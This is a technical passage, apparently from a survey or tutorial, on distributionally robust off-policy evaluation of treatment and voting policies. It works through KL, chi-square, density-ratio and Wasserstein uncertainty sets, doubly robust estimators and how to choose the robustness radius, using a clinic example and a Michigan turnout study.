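KL divergence measures how different the data would look after a change, but it doesn't account for how much the change harms a policy, as two of the clinic's changes show. When the nursing home opens and group 2 grows from 20% to 50% of patients, the divergence from the log is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. When the infection becomes partly resistant and A's success rate in group 1 falls from 0.75 to 0.60, the divergence is 0.8 × [0.60 ln(0.60/0.75) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.25)] = 0.043. The first divergence is about five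 times the second, yet "A for everyone" has a value of 0.625 after the nursing home opens and only 0.58 after resistance develops.

### From infinitely many environments to one number

Nobody can check every environment in the set one by one. Blanchet and colleagues replace that search with a search over a single positive number α. Write W(α) = E_P₀[exp(−R(π)/α)]. Then

V_δ(π) = sup over α of { −α ln W(α) − αδ }.

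The derivation is short. Pick any α and build a tilted environment Q_α by multiplying the probability of each case by exp(−R(π)/α) and dividing by W(α), so that the probabilities still sum to 1. For any environment P, the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(P ‖ Q_α) = KL(P ‖ P₀) + E_P[R(π)]/α + ln W(α).

The left side can't be negative, and KL(P ‖ P₀) is at most δ for every P in the set. Rearranging gives

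E_P[R(π)] ≥ −α ln W(α) − αδ.

Every α therefore gives a lower bound on the policy's value across the set. At one particular α, the tilted environment Q_α lies exactly at distance δ. Setting P = Q_α for this α turns both inequalities into equalities, so the policy's value in Q_α equals the lower bound. That bound is the highest of the lower bounds and is also the robust value.

For a success-or-failure reward, W(α) is easy to write down. "A for everyone" succeeds with 70% of patients, so W(α) = 0.3 + 0.7 e^(−1/α). With δ = 0.02 the floors are:

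| α | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor under the value | 0.564 | 0.604 | 0.606 | 0.593 | 0.489 |

The robust value is 0.606, which a direct calculation confirms. The nearest environment in which the candidate's success rate is q has a divergence of q ln(q/0.7) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.3), which is 0.020 at q = 0.606. With δ = 0.2, the best α is 0.78 and the robust value is 0.394.

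Increasing the radius δ tenfold roughly triples the loss, from 0.094 to 0.306. For small δ, the loss is about √(2δ · Var(R)), which is 0.092 when δ = 0.02. Once δ reaches ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2, the set includes an environment in which treatment fails for every patient, and the robust value is zero.

### What the worst environment looks like

Blanchet and colleagues prove that the tilted environment at the best α is the only one in the set that attains the worst-case value. It weights each case in proportion to exp(−R/α), so weight rises exponentially as reward falls. In the clinic, a failure counts 1.5 times as much as a success when δ = 0.02 and 3.6 times as much when δ = 0.2.

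An analyst can therefore inspect the worst environment and judge whether it is plausible. For δ = 0.02, group 2's share of patients rises only from 20% to 22%. Most of the loss in value comes from lower success rates on A, which fall from 0.75 to 0.66 in group 1 and from 0.50 to 0.40 in group 2. If the clinic is worried about a new nursing home and has no reason to think that A will work less well, this worst case does not match its concern.

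The exponential weights also penalise variable outcomes. In simulations by Blanchet and colleagues, policies trained for robust value chose the less noisy actions more often. That is reasonable if noisier actions are also more fragile when the environment changes, but they needn't be. Suppose a treatment's outcomes were graded from 0 to 1 and every logged patient scored 0.70. The robust value would be 0.70 for any δ, because the log contains no lower score to give more weight to, even though a resistant strain could still make the treatment ineffective.

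### Computing it from the log

W(α) is an ordinary policy value in which exp(−r/α) takes the place of the reward, so importance weighting works here too. Blanchet and colleagues use self-normalised weights, Ŵ(α) = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−rᵢ/α) / Σᵢ wᵢ, and then proceed as follows:

1. Choose a radius δ and a starting value for α.
2. Compute each record's importance weight wᵢ from the known propensities.
3. At the current α, compute Ŵ(α) and the slope and curvature of φ̂(α) = −α ln Ŵ(α) − αδ.
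4. Subtract slope/curvature from α, which is one step of Newton's method.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until α settles, and return φ̂(α).

The function φ̂ is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. Its slope is the tilted environment's divergence from the log, minus δ, so the procedure stops when the tilted environment reaches the edge of the set. Fast convergence is guaranteed only near the maximum. In the clinic, starting from α = 2 gives steps to 2.30, 2.39 and 2.40, but starting from α = 10 gives a first step to about −77. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Kallus, Mao and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of step but forces α to stay positive.

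Self-normalising the weights is optional in ordinary OPE but essential here. If the coin had sent only 480 of the 1,000 patients to A, the weights would average 0.96, and without normalisation the term −α ln Ŵ(α) would gain 0.041α. That exceeds the penalty of 0.02α, so the estimate would rise without limit as α increased. More than a quarter of the logs the coin could produce would have this problem. Kallus and colleagues show that the unnormalised version degenerates even when overlap is good.

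### When the propensities are unknown

The clinic knows the probability of its coin, but a hospital whose doctors choose treatments has to estimate the propensities from its records. Suppose an analyst estimates the chance of receiving A as 0.8 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2, when it was 0.5 in both. Group 2 patients then get too much weight, which lowers the estimated success rate from 0.70 to 0.679 and the estimated robust value at δ = 0.02 from 0.606 to 0.583.

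A flexible machine-learning model would correct this eventually, though perhaps slowly. In conference slides on their method, Kallus and colleagues describe the propensity error as "first-order", meaning that it causes a proportional error in the weighted estimate. If the propensity error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of records, a log 100 times as large reduces the error in the robust value by a factor of about 3, compared with 10 if the propensities were known.

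For any fixed α, the ordinary doubly robust estimator would deal with this, using an outcome model that predicts exp(−R/α). But the best α isn't known in advance, and each candidate value of α calls for its own regression, so the direct approach would need infinitely many. (The clinic escapes this because its reward is success or failure. A predicted success rate determines the average of exp(−R/α) for every α. Graded rewards offer no such shortcut.)

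Kallus and colleagues avoid it by fitting the regressions at just one α, a rough first estimate of the best one. This is what "localized" means in the name of their method:

1. Divide the log into folds. They suggest five.
2. For each fold, fit a propensity model on all the other records.
3. Split those other records in half. Use one half to get a rough α with the weighted estimator. On the other half, fit two regressions at that α, predicting exp(−R/α) and R · exp(−R/α) from the context and action.
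4. Apply the fitted models to the records in the fold, adding weighted corrections as in the ordinary doubly robust estimator.
5. Pool the folds, solve for the α at which the slope of φ is zero, and compute the robust value there.

The method needs the second regression because the slope depends on the average of R · exp(−R/α). With both regressions, small errors in the fitted models affect the answer only through products of those errors, a property called Neyman orthogonality, so a rough value of α is good enough.

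The precise condition is that the propensity error, multiplied by the sum of the regression error and the error in the rough α, shrinks faster than 1/√n. If the rough α comes from the weighted estimator, it is enough for the propensity and regression errors each to shrink faster than n^(-1/4). The estimate is then approximately normal in large samples and has the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach. The weighted estimator doesn't reach that minimum even with known propensities. In the clinic, reaching it would lower the standard error at δ = 0.02 only from 0.0220 to 0.0217, because a patient's group predicts recovery weakly.

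Kallus and colleagues compared the two estimators in a simulation with five actions and radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Given enough data, the doubly robust estimator had the lower mean squared error in every setting, by up to a factor of ten according to their slides. With at least 10,000 records, it did about as well with estimated propensities as the methods that used the true ones. It could be less stable than weighting when the log was small, the propensities were unknown and δ was large, and hospitals with modest records may well face all three conditions.

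Finding a good policy is harder than evaluating one. Each policy has its own best α, so localization no longer helps. The version that fits regressions for every α improved the robust value of the learned policy by only about 1% at δ = 0.1, and its running time grows with the square of the number of records. Kallus and colleagues therefore recommend learning a policy with both methods and using the localized estimator to choose between them.

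Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing*, extend the localized estimator to prices. A price can take any value in a range, so almost no recorded price equals the one the candidate policy would set. They therefore also use records with nearby prices, giving less weight to those further away. The estimator still requires only three kinds of fitted model, but its precision now depends on how many records have prices close to the candidate's.

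### Other ways to draw the boundary

KL divergence is an f-divergence, meaning that it averages a convex function f of the density ratio t = P(z)/P₀(z) over the logged environment P₀, with f(1) = 0. KL uses t ln t − t + 1 and chi-square uses (t − 1)². *Improving Offline Contextual Bandits with Distributional Robustness* (Sakhi, Faury and Vasile, 2020) also lists the Burg entropy, which is KL with P and P₀ swapped. This divergence is infinite if P gives zero probability to any logged outcome.

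These sets also have duals. Kallus and colleagues give a general dual with two variables, and Blanchet and colleagues give a one-variable dual for a family that includes chi-square. In the chi-square case, only rewards below some threshold matter, and the penalty depends on their squared shortfalls below that threshold.

A simpler set directly limits the density ratio, so no case becomes more than Γ times as common. The robust value is then the average over the worst 1/Γ of cases, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). With Γ = 2, "A for everyone" has a robust value of 0.40, since failures can make up at most 60% of patients. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) handles KL, chi-square and CVaR sets with one algorithm.

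To compare the three kinds of set, choose each radius so that the clinic's candidate has a robust value of 0.606, and then see how common each set allows a 1-in-1,000 event to become:

| Set | Radius | Robust value in the clinic | A 1-in-1,000 event can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.02 | 0.606 | 12 in 1,000 |
| Chi-square | 0.042 | 0.606 | 7.5 in 1,000 |
| Density-ratio limit | 1.31 | 0.606 | 1.3 in 1,000 |

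The choice makes little difference for ordinary successes and failures, but it matters a lot if a treatment occasionally kills a patient. An analyst who then picks the ratio limit for its simplicity is assuming that deaths will stay almost as rare as they were.

None of the three sets includes a case that has probability zero in the logged environment. Such a case has P(z) > 0 and P₀(z) = 0, which makes the ratio in the KL formula, and therefore the divergence, infinite. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Shen, Xu and Zavlanos, 2023) gives an example in which two patient populations have infinite KL divergence although their age distributions differ only at 55 and 60. In a second example, two populations both have a divergence of 0.21 from the logged one, although one of them contains fewer high-risk patients and would be easier to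 treat. KL divergence ignores how similar two patients are, so if the log contains only 55-year-olds, a population has infinite divergence from it whether it includes 60-year-olds or newborns.

Shen and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the cheapest total cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other. They charge the squared distance moved, so shifting 10% of patients from age 55 to 60 costs 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. For a set of radius ε and moving cost c, the robust value in terms of rewards is

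sup over λ ≥ 0 of { E_P₀[ min over ζ of ( r(ζ) + λ c(z, ζ) ) ] − λε }.

The method replaces each logged case z with the worst case ζ that is close to it. It has to search for ζ for every record, which makes it slower than the KL version. Shen and colleagues offer a smoothed approximation that requires less computation.

A Wasserstein set can contain 60-year-olds, but the log has no data on how they respond to A, and the analyst needs r(ζ) for these unrecorded cases to evaluate the formula. Shen and colleagues' theory assumes a known, finite list of contexts, each with positive probability in the logged environment. Their method can therefore handle a patient type missing from a sample by chance, or an outcome never seen before, but not a type that the clinic never admitted. Covering that type requires a further assumption about how those patients would respond, whichever distance the analyst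 uses.

### Allowing only some parts of the environment to change

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* that KL sets over the whole joint distribution are too pessimistic when only the mix of cases can change. The clinic example supports this. The smallest KL set that includes the nursing home (δ = 0.22) gives a robust value of about 0.38, although the candidate's value would be 0.625 with the nursing home next door.

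Mandal's sets avoid this by varying only the distribution of contexts. With such a set, the candidate's robust value is 0.68 at δ = 0.02 and 0.63 at δ = 0.2, compared with 0.61 and 0.39 for the joint sets. The values are higher because of a stronger assumption, that A works exactly as it did in the log in every environment in the set. The set therefore excludes the resistant infection at any radius. Mandal also describes a version for known subgroups that varies only their proportions, which fits the clinic's two groups exactly.

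Guo and colleagues instead assume that the analyst knows the new mix of contexts and that responses don't change, and they apply the worst case when fitting the outcome model. Their method, robust regression, chooses predictions that do well against the least favourable reward distribution that still matches certain averages in the log. The predictions follow the data where the log has many cases like those the candidate will meet, and move towards a default guess, chosen in advance, where it has few.

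If the clinic had never given A to group 2, the method would return the default for those patients. A default of 0 would give "A for everyone" a value of about 0.60, the lowest that the data allow, and a default of 0.75 would give 0.75, so how conservative the estimate is depends on the default. In Guo and colleagues' benchmark tests, the method was more accurate than strong alternatives in over 90% of conditions where only the policy changed, and in over 72% where the mix of contexts changed too. These results don't show that the estimate is a lower bound.

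### What a larger log improves

The same mathematics can serve two purposes, one of which is to cover sampling error. CoinDICE does this with a shrinking set of reweighted rows. Sakhi and colleagues also use such a set, with radius ρ/n, where ρ is a quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The lowest and highest averages over the set form a confidence interval whose coverage approaches the stated level as the sample size n grows. Sakhi and colleagues report satisfactory coverage in finite samples too.

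The other purpose is to cover a changed environment, with a fixed radius. The table below gives 95% lower bounds for "A for everyone" in both cases, assuming that the estimates come out exactly right:

| Records | Value in the logged environment (radius 2.7/n) | Robust value (KL, δ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.650 | 0.570 |
| 10,000 | 0.684 | 0.595 |
| 100,000 | 0.695 | 0.602 |
| Limit | 0.700 | 0.606 |

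A bound on the robust value has to allow for both problems, which is why it is 0.570 at 1,000 records and not 0.606.

Sampling-error sets and shift sets differ in more than size. A sampling-error set reweights rows of the log, so it includes logs in which the coin landed on B unusually often. That variation causes sampling error but doesn't change how patients respond. In practice, the two sets differ in where the formula puts the importance weight, w. Blanchet and colleagues multiply exp(−r/α) by w. They point out that another published estimator, which puts the weight inside the exponential as exp(−wr/α), doesn't converge to the robust value. For the clinic with δ = 0.02, it would converge to 0.51 instead of 0.606.

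Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, apply Wasserstein sets to sequences of decisions and separate the two purposes. In their stochastic setting, the environment stays the same and the set yields a confidence interval for the policy's value. In their adversarial setting, the environment changes and they give confidence intervals for the worst-case reward. KL sets also extend to sequences, and *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) places them around the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

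For one-step decisions, Blanchet and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for the weighted estimator of the robust value. If the best α is positive, then as n grows,

√n ( V̂_δ(π) − V_δ(π) ) → Normal(0, σ²),

σ² = (α² / W(α)²) · E_P₀[ (exp(−R(π)/α) − W(α))² / μ(π(x) | x) ],

where μ is the logging policy and both expressions use the best α. In the clinic with δ = 0.02, σ² is 0.48 and the standard error with 1,000 records is 0.022, which produces the bound of 0.570.

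The theorem applies to one policy and one δ, both fixed in advance. It assumes known propensities, overlap, no hidden confounding, and bounded rewards with no arbitrarily rare values. Then, as n grows, the estimate converges to the robust value, with an error that is roughly normal and shrinks like 1/√n. The theorem gives no guarantee for any particular finite n.

The method does not determine whether the deployment environment lies in the set. Blanchet and colleagues write that it lets one evaluate a policy in a new environment from the training data alone. That claim is too strong, because the floor they estimate holds only for environments within δ of the logged one. With a million records, the clinic could estimate its floor of 0.606 to within about 0.001, but the resistant infection, at a divergence of 0.043, lies outside the set and would still lower the candidate's value to 0.58.

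## Choosing which changes to guard against, and how large

The radius of an uncertainty set can't be interpreted until the analyst decides what may change. Suppose the clinic sets a limit of Γ = 2, so that nothing may become more than twice as common as in the log. If the limit applies to individual outcomes, "A for everyone" has a robust value of 0.40. If it applies only to the mix of groups, group 2 can grow from 20% to 40%, and the robust value is 0.65. A clinic that requires a robust value of at least 0.60 would reject this policy in the first case and accept it in the second.

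When only the mix of patient groups changes, the candidate's value is 0.75 − 0.25g, where g is group 2's share of patients. The coin policy's value is 0.60 at every mix, so the candidate is worse only when group 2 makes up more than 60% of patients, three times its share in the log.

KL sets depend just as much on what may change. These are the robust values of "A for everyone" at two radii:

| What may change | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.2 |
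|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of groups | 0.679 | 0.629 |
| Only the success rates within each group | 0.608 | 0.401 |
| Both, under one joint limit | 0.606 | 0.394 |

Most of the loss in the worst joint environment comes from lower success rates, so the floor rises a lot if we rule out changes in outcomes but barely rises if we rule out changes in the mix.

### Asking experts what can change

Singh and colleagues ask a domain expert to name the features that may shift, because in real data sets often only some of them do. Their method, ROPE (Robust OPE), allows the distribution of the named features Z to change until some values are 1/α times as common as before, so α = 0.5 corresponds to Γ = 2. Everything else stays as it was in the log, including how each kind of case responds to treatment. α is the smallest share of the logged population that must resemble the population at deployment.

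The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply each recorded reward by its importance weight.
2. Average the weighted rewards within each value of Z.
3. Rank the population by those averages and take the mean of the worst α share.

A joint set ranks individual outcomes instead. In the clinic, the worst half of individual outcomes contains all the failures (30% of patients) and 20% of patients who recovered, so the recovery rate is 0.40. The worst half by group contains all of group 2 (20% of patients) and enough of group 1 to make up the other 30%, so the recovery rate is 0.65. If Z is continuous, like age, few records share a value, so Singh and colleagues have to assume that average reward changes smoothly with Z.

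Singh and colleagues first tested ROPE on synthetic data with two features and two treatments. They shifted the distribution of one feature and specified that feature as an input to ROPE. They then compared each method's estimate from 2,000 records with the policy's true value in the shifted environment. When the environment had barely changed, a plain average with no allowance for shift had the lowest squared error. ROPE did best for moderate shifts, but the joint set did better than ROPE for large ones. They call choosing the level of robustness a challenging open problem.

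In the clinic example, the broader set can score better even when the expert has named the right feature. If group 2 completely replaces group 1, the candidate's true value is 0.50, which is closer to the joint set's 0.40 than to the restricted set's 0.65. The shift is larger than the restricted set allows, and the joint set's extra pessimism happens to make up for this. Squared error is also a questionable score for a value meant as a floor. With group 2 at 80%, the restricted set's 0.65 would have a smaller squared error than the joint set's 0.40, even though 0.65 is more than the 0.55 the candidate would earn.

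The second test used public data on 5,528 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies from person to person. The data include each patient's correct dose, so the true value of any dosing policy is easy to compute. The reward was 1 for a correct dosing decision and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues fitted a policy by linear regression, and it did worse on patients whose race was listed as unknown. They then gradually increased that group's share of the test data by removing patients with a recorded race.

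ROPE, with race as the named feature, had a lower error than either the joint set or importance weighting alone. The joint set's mean squared error was about 0.7, compared with about 0.1 for the plain average. An error of 0.7 is equivalent to missing the true value by about 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a lower bound that far below the true value would rule out almost any policy. The test favoured ROPE, though, because the experimenters created the shift and so knew which feature to name. If a hospital's expert named age and the change was in race, ROPE would give no guarantee.

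### Separate limits for cases and outcomes

An analyst who can't rule out either kind of change can limit each one separately. *Factored DRO* (Mu, Chandak and colleagues, 2022) does this in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which means optimising against the worst case in a set of distributions. It uses one radius, δ_x, for the distribution of contexts and another, δ_c, for the rewards of each action in each context. The calculation first lowers the expected reward in every context as far as δ_c allows. It then shifts the mix of contexts towards those that now do worst, as far as δ_x allows.

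With δ_c = 0.02, A's success rate falls to 0.66 in group 1 and 0.40 in group 2. With δ_x = 0.22, group 2 grows to 50%, as it did when the nursing home opened. The robust value is 0.53. The two KL divergences add up, so every environment in this set is also in the joint set of radius 0.24. The joint set has a robust value of only 0.36, because it also includes environments where nearly all of the divergence is in the outcomes.

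Joint KL sets have another weakness when the reward is success or failure. A policy's robust value then depends only on its average success rate and never falls as that rate rises. The clinic's tailored policy, with an average of 0.74, is therefore at least as robust as "A for everyone" at every radius. A search for the most robust policy returns the one with the best average. Mu and colleagues observed this in their experiments and cite a proof of a similar result for classifiers.

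In their simulation, a factored policy trained with a fixed δ_x did worse than a non-robust one when the population barely changed, and much better when it changed a lot. They also trained policies on voting records from one Michigan city and evaluated them in others, where the factored method outperformed the joint and non-robust ones. However, they chose cities whose populations differed greatly, and they set δ_c to 0.001 in their main experiments because they expected mostly context shifts. An analyst facing an unfamiliar city would know less about which shifts to expect and how large they might be.

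In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) guard against the worst case only for changes in outcomes, meaning how people respond. They argue that covariates, the recorded facts about incoming cases, are often available from the deployment site, so an analyst can measure a change in the mix of cases and correct for it. A change in how people respond can't be estimated from covariates.

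Each context in their set has its own KL limit and therefore its own best value of the dual variable α. They fit α and a second dual variable as functions of the context. They also fit a propensity model and a regression on separate parts of the log, and apply a weighted doubly robust correction. The error of the final estimate shrinks like 1/√n even if the fitted models converge more slowly. The method handles continuous covariates, whereas the theory in *Factored DRO* requires a finite list of contexts.

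*Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) also objects that joint sets are so large that they lead to overly cautious policies. It models uncertainty in particular conditional distributions instead of allowing every environment within some distance of the log.

### Correcting for a mix the analyst has sampled

Suppose the clinic notes the groups of 200 arrivals after the nursing home opens, and 100 of them are in group 2. It can now estimate the candidate's value for the new mix by adding a second weight to the usual formula:

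V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [q(xᵢ) / p(xᵢ)] wᵢ rᵢ,

where p is the frequency of each context in the log and q its frequency at deployment. Group 2 records get an extra weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and group 1 records get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The estimate is 0.625, the candidate's true value with the nursing home next door, provided that both groups respond to A as before.

Even if the clinic estimates each group's success rate separately, the standard error rises from 0.020 for the original estimate to about 0.029, because half the estimate now depends on the 100 group 2 patients who received A. The 95% lower bound is 0.58, so the clinic can't yet be confident that the candidate would reach 0.60. Adding an outcome-only set with δ = 0.02 to guard against weaker treatment effects would lower the robust value to 0.53. Using two separate limits gave the same figure, but here the clinic has measured the mix and assumes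 the worst case only for the outcomes.

Reweighting becomes harder with many covariates. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, point out that reweighting tends to have high variance and that estimating the density ratio requires data from both populations. They consider the case where the analyst has only partial knowledge of the new population. In their example, a heart study recruited too many elderly men, and besides the study data the analyst knows only that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45.

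Sutter and colleagues' method picks the distribution closest to the log, in KL divergence, that agrees with the known facts. It then takes a worst case around that distribution to allow for sampling error. The selected distribution is a best guess about the shift, and the method doesn't protect against other shifts that fit the same facts. If the clinic knew only that group 2 would make up between 40% and 60% of patients, the method would choose 40%, the share closest to the log's, which gives the candidate a value of 0.65. The candidate's value could be as low as 0.60 within that range. Sutter and colleagues prove their guarantee for the selected distribution, so it applies to the deployment population only if the two match.

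### Voters in 101 Michigan cities

The voting study by Blanchet and colleagues tests robust policies on differences between real places. Its data come from an experiment on turnout in Michigan's August 2006 primary election, with 180,002 voters, each from a different household. The experimenters randomly chose one of five actions for each household:

| Action | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10/18 | 0.30 |
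| A letter urging people to do their civic duty | 2/18 | 0.32 |
| A letter saying that researchers were watching whether they voted | 2/18 | 0.34 |
| A letter listing the household's own voting history | 2/18 | 0.36 |
| A letter that also listed the neighbours' voting histories | 2/18 | 0.38 |

The reward was 1 if a person voted and 0 if not, minus the cost of the action. Without a cost, the best policy would be to send everyone the neighbours letter, which put the most social pressure on people to vote. Blanchet and colleagues set each action's cost close to the average turnout under that action, so giving everyone in the data the same action would earn an average reward of about zero.

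They held out each of the 101 cities in turn and trained five decision trees on the other 100. Each tree had up to four final branches and could use age, sex, household size and past voting. One tree maximised the ordinary average reward, and the other four maximised the robust value at δ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They then used importance weighting to estimate each tree's value in the held-out city.

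To find a reasonable δ, they randomly set aside a fifth of the training cities and estimated the KL divergence between those cities and the rest. They estimated the divergence in voters' characteristics and in how voters responded, then added the two. They repeated this 100 times, and about 90% of the estimates were below 0.2.

Across the held-out cities, the non-robust tree had a mean value of 0.0386 and a worst value of −0.2844. Blanchet and colleagues describe the robust trees' means as comparable, with a higher one at δ = 0.1, and report that their worst cities were less bad. The lower percentiles also improved:

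| Training radius | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0991 | −0.1104 | −0.0686 | −0.0358 |
| 0.1 | 0.0989 | −0.1007 | −0.0489 | −0.0223 |
| 0.2 | 0.0895 | −0.0785 | −0.0518 | −0.0217 |
| 0.3 | 0.0864 | −0.0677 | −0.0407 | −0.0190 |
| 0.4 | 0.0863 | −0.0677 | −0.0429 | −0.0202 |

These figures come from the preprint. Si, Zhang and colleagues later published the paper as *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* in *Management Science* (2023).

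Robust training seems to have helped in the worst cities without hurting the average. But part of the spread is sampling noise, which the percentiles don't separate from real differences between cities. Each letter went to only one voter in nine, so a voter whose letter matches the policy's choice has a weight of 9, compared with 1.8 when the policy's choice is to send nothing. If turnout is near its average, the standard error for a policy that sends everyone the neighbours letter is about 0.035 in a city of average size (1,782 voters). In a city of 200 it is about 0.10, as large as the spread in the table. So the share of the spread due to noise depends heavily on how many of the 101 cities are small.

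Sampling noise also makes the robust trees look better. At δ = 0.4, the tree shown by Blanchet and colleagues chooses to do nothing for most voters. In a city of 200 voters, the estimated value of doing nothing has a standard error of only about 0.04. A policy that mails fewer letters would therefore have better low percentiles even if all 101 cities were identical. Since the propensities are known, one could estimate each city's sampling variance and subtract it before comparing the policies.

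A low value doesn't necessarily mean that the policy failed. In a city where 15% of people vote without a letter, a policy of doing nothing has a value of −0.15. Finding out whether a tree did harm would require comparing its value with that of doing nothing in the same city.

### What a radius of 0.2 allows

The tree is nearly degenerate because the set is so large. Under a policy of doing nothing, turnout is 30%. A set of radius 0.2 includes an environment in which turnout falls to 5%, and a set of any radius above 0.36 includes one in which nobody votes. If nobody votes, the actions differ only in cost, and doing nothing is the cheapest. Blanchet and colleagues attribute the tree's choice to doing nothing having the least variable reward.

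It is hard to believe that 5% turnout reflects typical differences between Michigan cities, even though the radius was estimated from those differences. The estimated δ combines differences in voters' characteristics with differences in their responses, and the joint set allows responses alone to change by the whole total. Separate limits on the two would prevent this. The costs also explain why the joint set affected the choice of policy here. With binary rewards, it would have returned the policy with the best average, but Mu and colleagues note that the different offset for each action made the rewards non-binary.

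In another respect, 0.2 may be too small. It comes from comparing a group of about 20 cities with the rest, but the policies were deployed in one city at a time. Pooling cities averages out many of their differences. Because KL divergence is convex, the group's divergence from the rest can't exceed the average of its members' divergences, weighted by size.

Estimating a separate divergence for each city would increase the sampling error. If two populations have the same distribution over k categories of features, their true KL divergence is zero, but the estimate from samples of n₁ and n₂ people averages about (k − 1)/2 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂). With 1,000 categories, comparing a fifth of the voters with the rest gives an average of about 0.02, while comparing one average-sized city with all the others gives about 0.3. Coarser categories would reduce this error but would miss differences within each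 category.

### Past shifts or a budget

Learning δ from past changes is the most direct method when there are enough of them. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies this method to forecasts, training the radius to match a high quantile of the forecast error given current conditions. A penalty on large sets prevents the method from getting good coverage by inflating the radius.

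*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives a radius with a coverage guarantee, assuming the calibration examples are independent draws from the same distribution. That radius shrinks to zero as the calibration data and simulated scenarios increase, so it can't cover a later change in the environment.

How reliably past data can indicate the size of the next shift depends on the number of past shifts as well as the number of records. If the next site, such as a city or hospital, is drawn at random from the same pool as m earlier ones, the chance that its shift is larger than any of theirs is about 1/(m + 1). That is 1% with 100 earlier cities and 17% with five earlier hospitals. With a million patient records from the five hospitals, their differences could be measured more precisely, but the chance would still be 17%.

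The other method Blanchet and colleagues suggest is to treat robustness as insurance. The decision-maker sets a limit on how much reward she will give up, then chooses the largest δ that keeps the fall in the best robust value within that limit. They describe choosing δ as "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure".

A budget reflects how large a loss the clinic can tolerate, which may have little to do with which changes it could face. If the clinic allows a fall of 0.05 from the tailored policy's 0.74, the joint KL radius is about 0.006. The partly resistant infection has a divergence of 0.043, about seven times that radius, so this budget excludes it no matter how likely it is.

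The fall in robust value also overstates the loss from choosing a robust policy. If the environment stays the same, the loss is the difference in ordinary value between the non-robust policy and the robust one. In the clinic, a joint KL set selects the tailored policy at every radius where the worst case is above zero, so the loss is zero, even though at δ = 0.2 the policy's robust value is 0.44, which is 0.30 below its ordinary value. Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that the actual loss is smaller than the amount budgeted for it, and in the voting data the ordinary value hardly changed as the training radius rose from 0 to 0.4.

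### The break-even size

No log can confirm a δ chosen in any of these ways. Suppose the clinic has two possible futures, one in which A keeps working and one in which resistance spreads next spring. Both begin with the same log, so no calculation on that log can distinguish them. Using past shifts doesn't solve the problem, because the analyst must still assume that the next change will be like the earlier ones. Theoretical work often leaves the choice to the user. Mandal, for instance, proves bounds for a radius the analyst supplies and leaves validation on real data from several sites to future work.

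It is best to calculate how large a change would reverse the decision, instead of trying to estimate δ. For the mix of patients, the break-even point is a group 2 share of 60%. This shift is equivalent to a KL divergence of 0.38. The clinic's staff may have no opinion about that number, but they can discuss whether the nursing home and any others planned nearby could triple group 2's share.

The break-even size of an outcome shift can also be expressed in ordinary units. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses a Wasserstein set that lets the outcomes in each context move by a total of α, and shows that the worst case lowers a policy's value by α where it commits to one treatment and by α/2 where it randomises equally between two. The worst-case value is then 0.70 − α for "A for everyone" and 0.60 − α/2 for the coin, and the two are equal at α = 0.20. In the environment where they tie,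 A's success rate is 20 percentage points lower in both groups and B works as well as before. A doctor who knows how quickly resistance has spread elsewhere can judge whether such a drop is likely.

The two changes can also happen together. If group 2's share is g and A's success rate drops by d in both groups, the candidate and the coin are equal when

d = 0.30 − 0.5g.

With group 2 at 40%, a drop of 10 points is enough. Reporting only the separate figures, 60% and 20 points, would make the candidate look safer than it is.

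The break-even size also has sampling error, because the clinic's estimate of how much worse A is for group 2 comes from 100 patients on each treatment. If the clinic uses a 95% lower bound on the candidate's advantage over the coin instead of the estimate, the break-even share of group 2 falls from 60% to about 48%. The nursing home brings that share to 50%, slightly above the new break-even point, so the log no longer supports the switch.

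Break-even sizes are less helpful for joint KL sets. The candidate's robust value falls to 0.60 at δ = 0.023, but the coin's value would usually change in that environment too. The smallest change that makes the two equal depends on whether the patients who recover on A are the same ones who would recover on B, which is impossible to learn from any log. That size is between 0.026 and 0.088, and is 0.041 if the two outcomes are independent within each group. The partly resistant infection is slightly further away, at 0.043, but the candidate still beats the coin there. A change larger than the break-even size can therefore leave the candidate ahead if it goes in a different direction from the worst case.

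Mu and colleagues suggest showing people the worst-case distribution so they can judge whether it is realistic. This would have exposed the 5% turnout in Michigan. But people can only debate the changes that someone has thought to include. A clinic could discuss nursing homes and resistant infections at length and still be unprepared when it starts treating children.

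## Decisions in sequence and changes that accumulate

A small change in the environment usually has a small effect when a policy makes one decision per case, but the effect can grow over a long sequence of decisions. Suppose patients treated under a hospital's candidate policy have a 99% chance of surviving each day. Their chance of surviving 50 days is then 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. If the daily chance drops to 98%, the 50-day chance drops to 36.4%.

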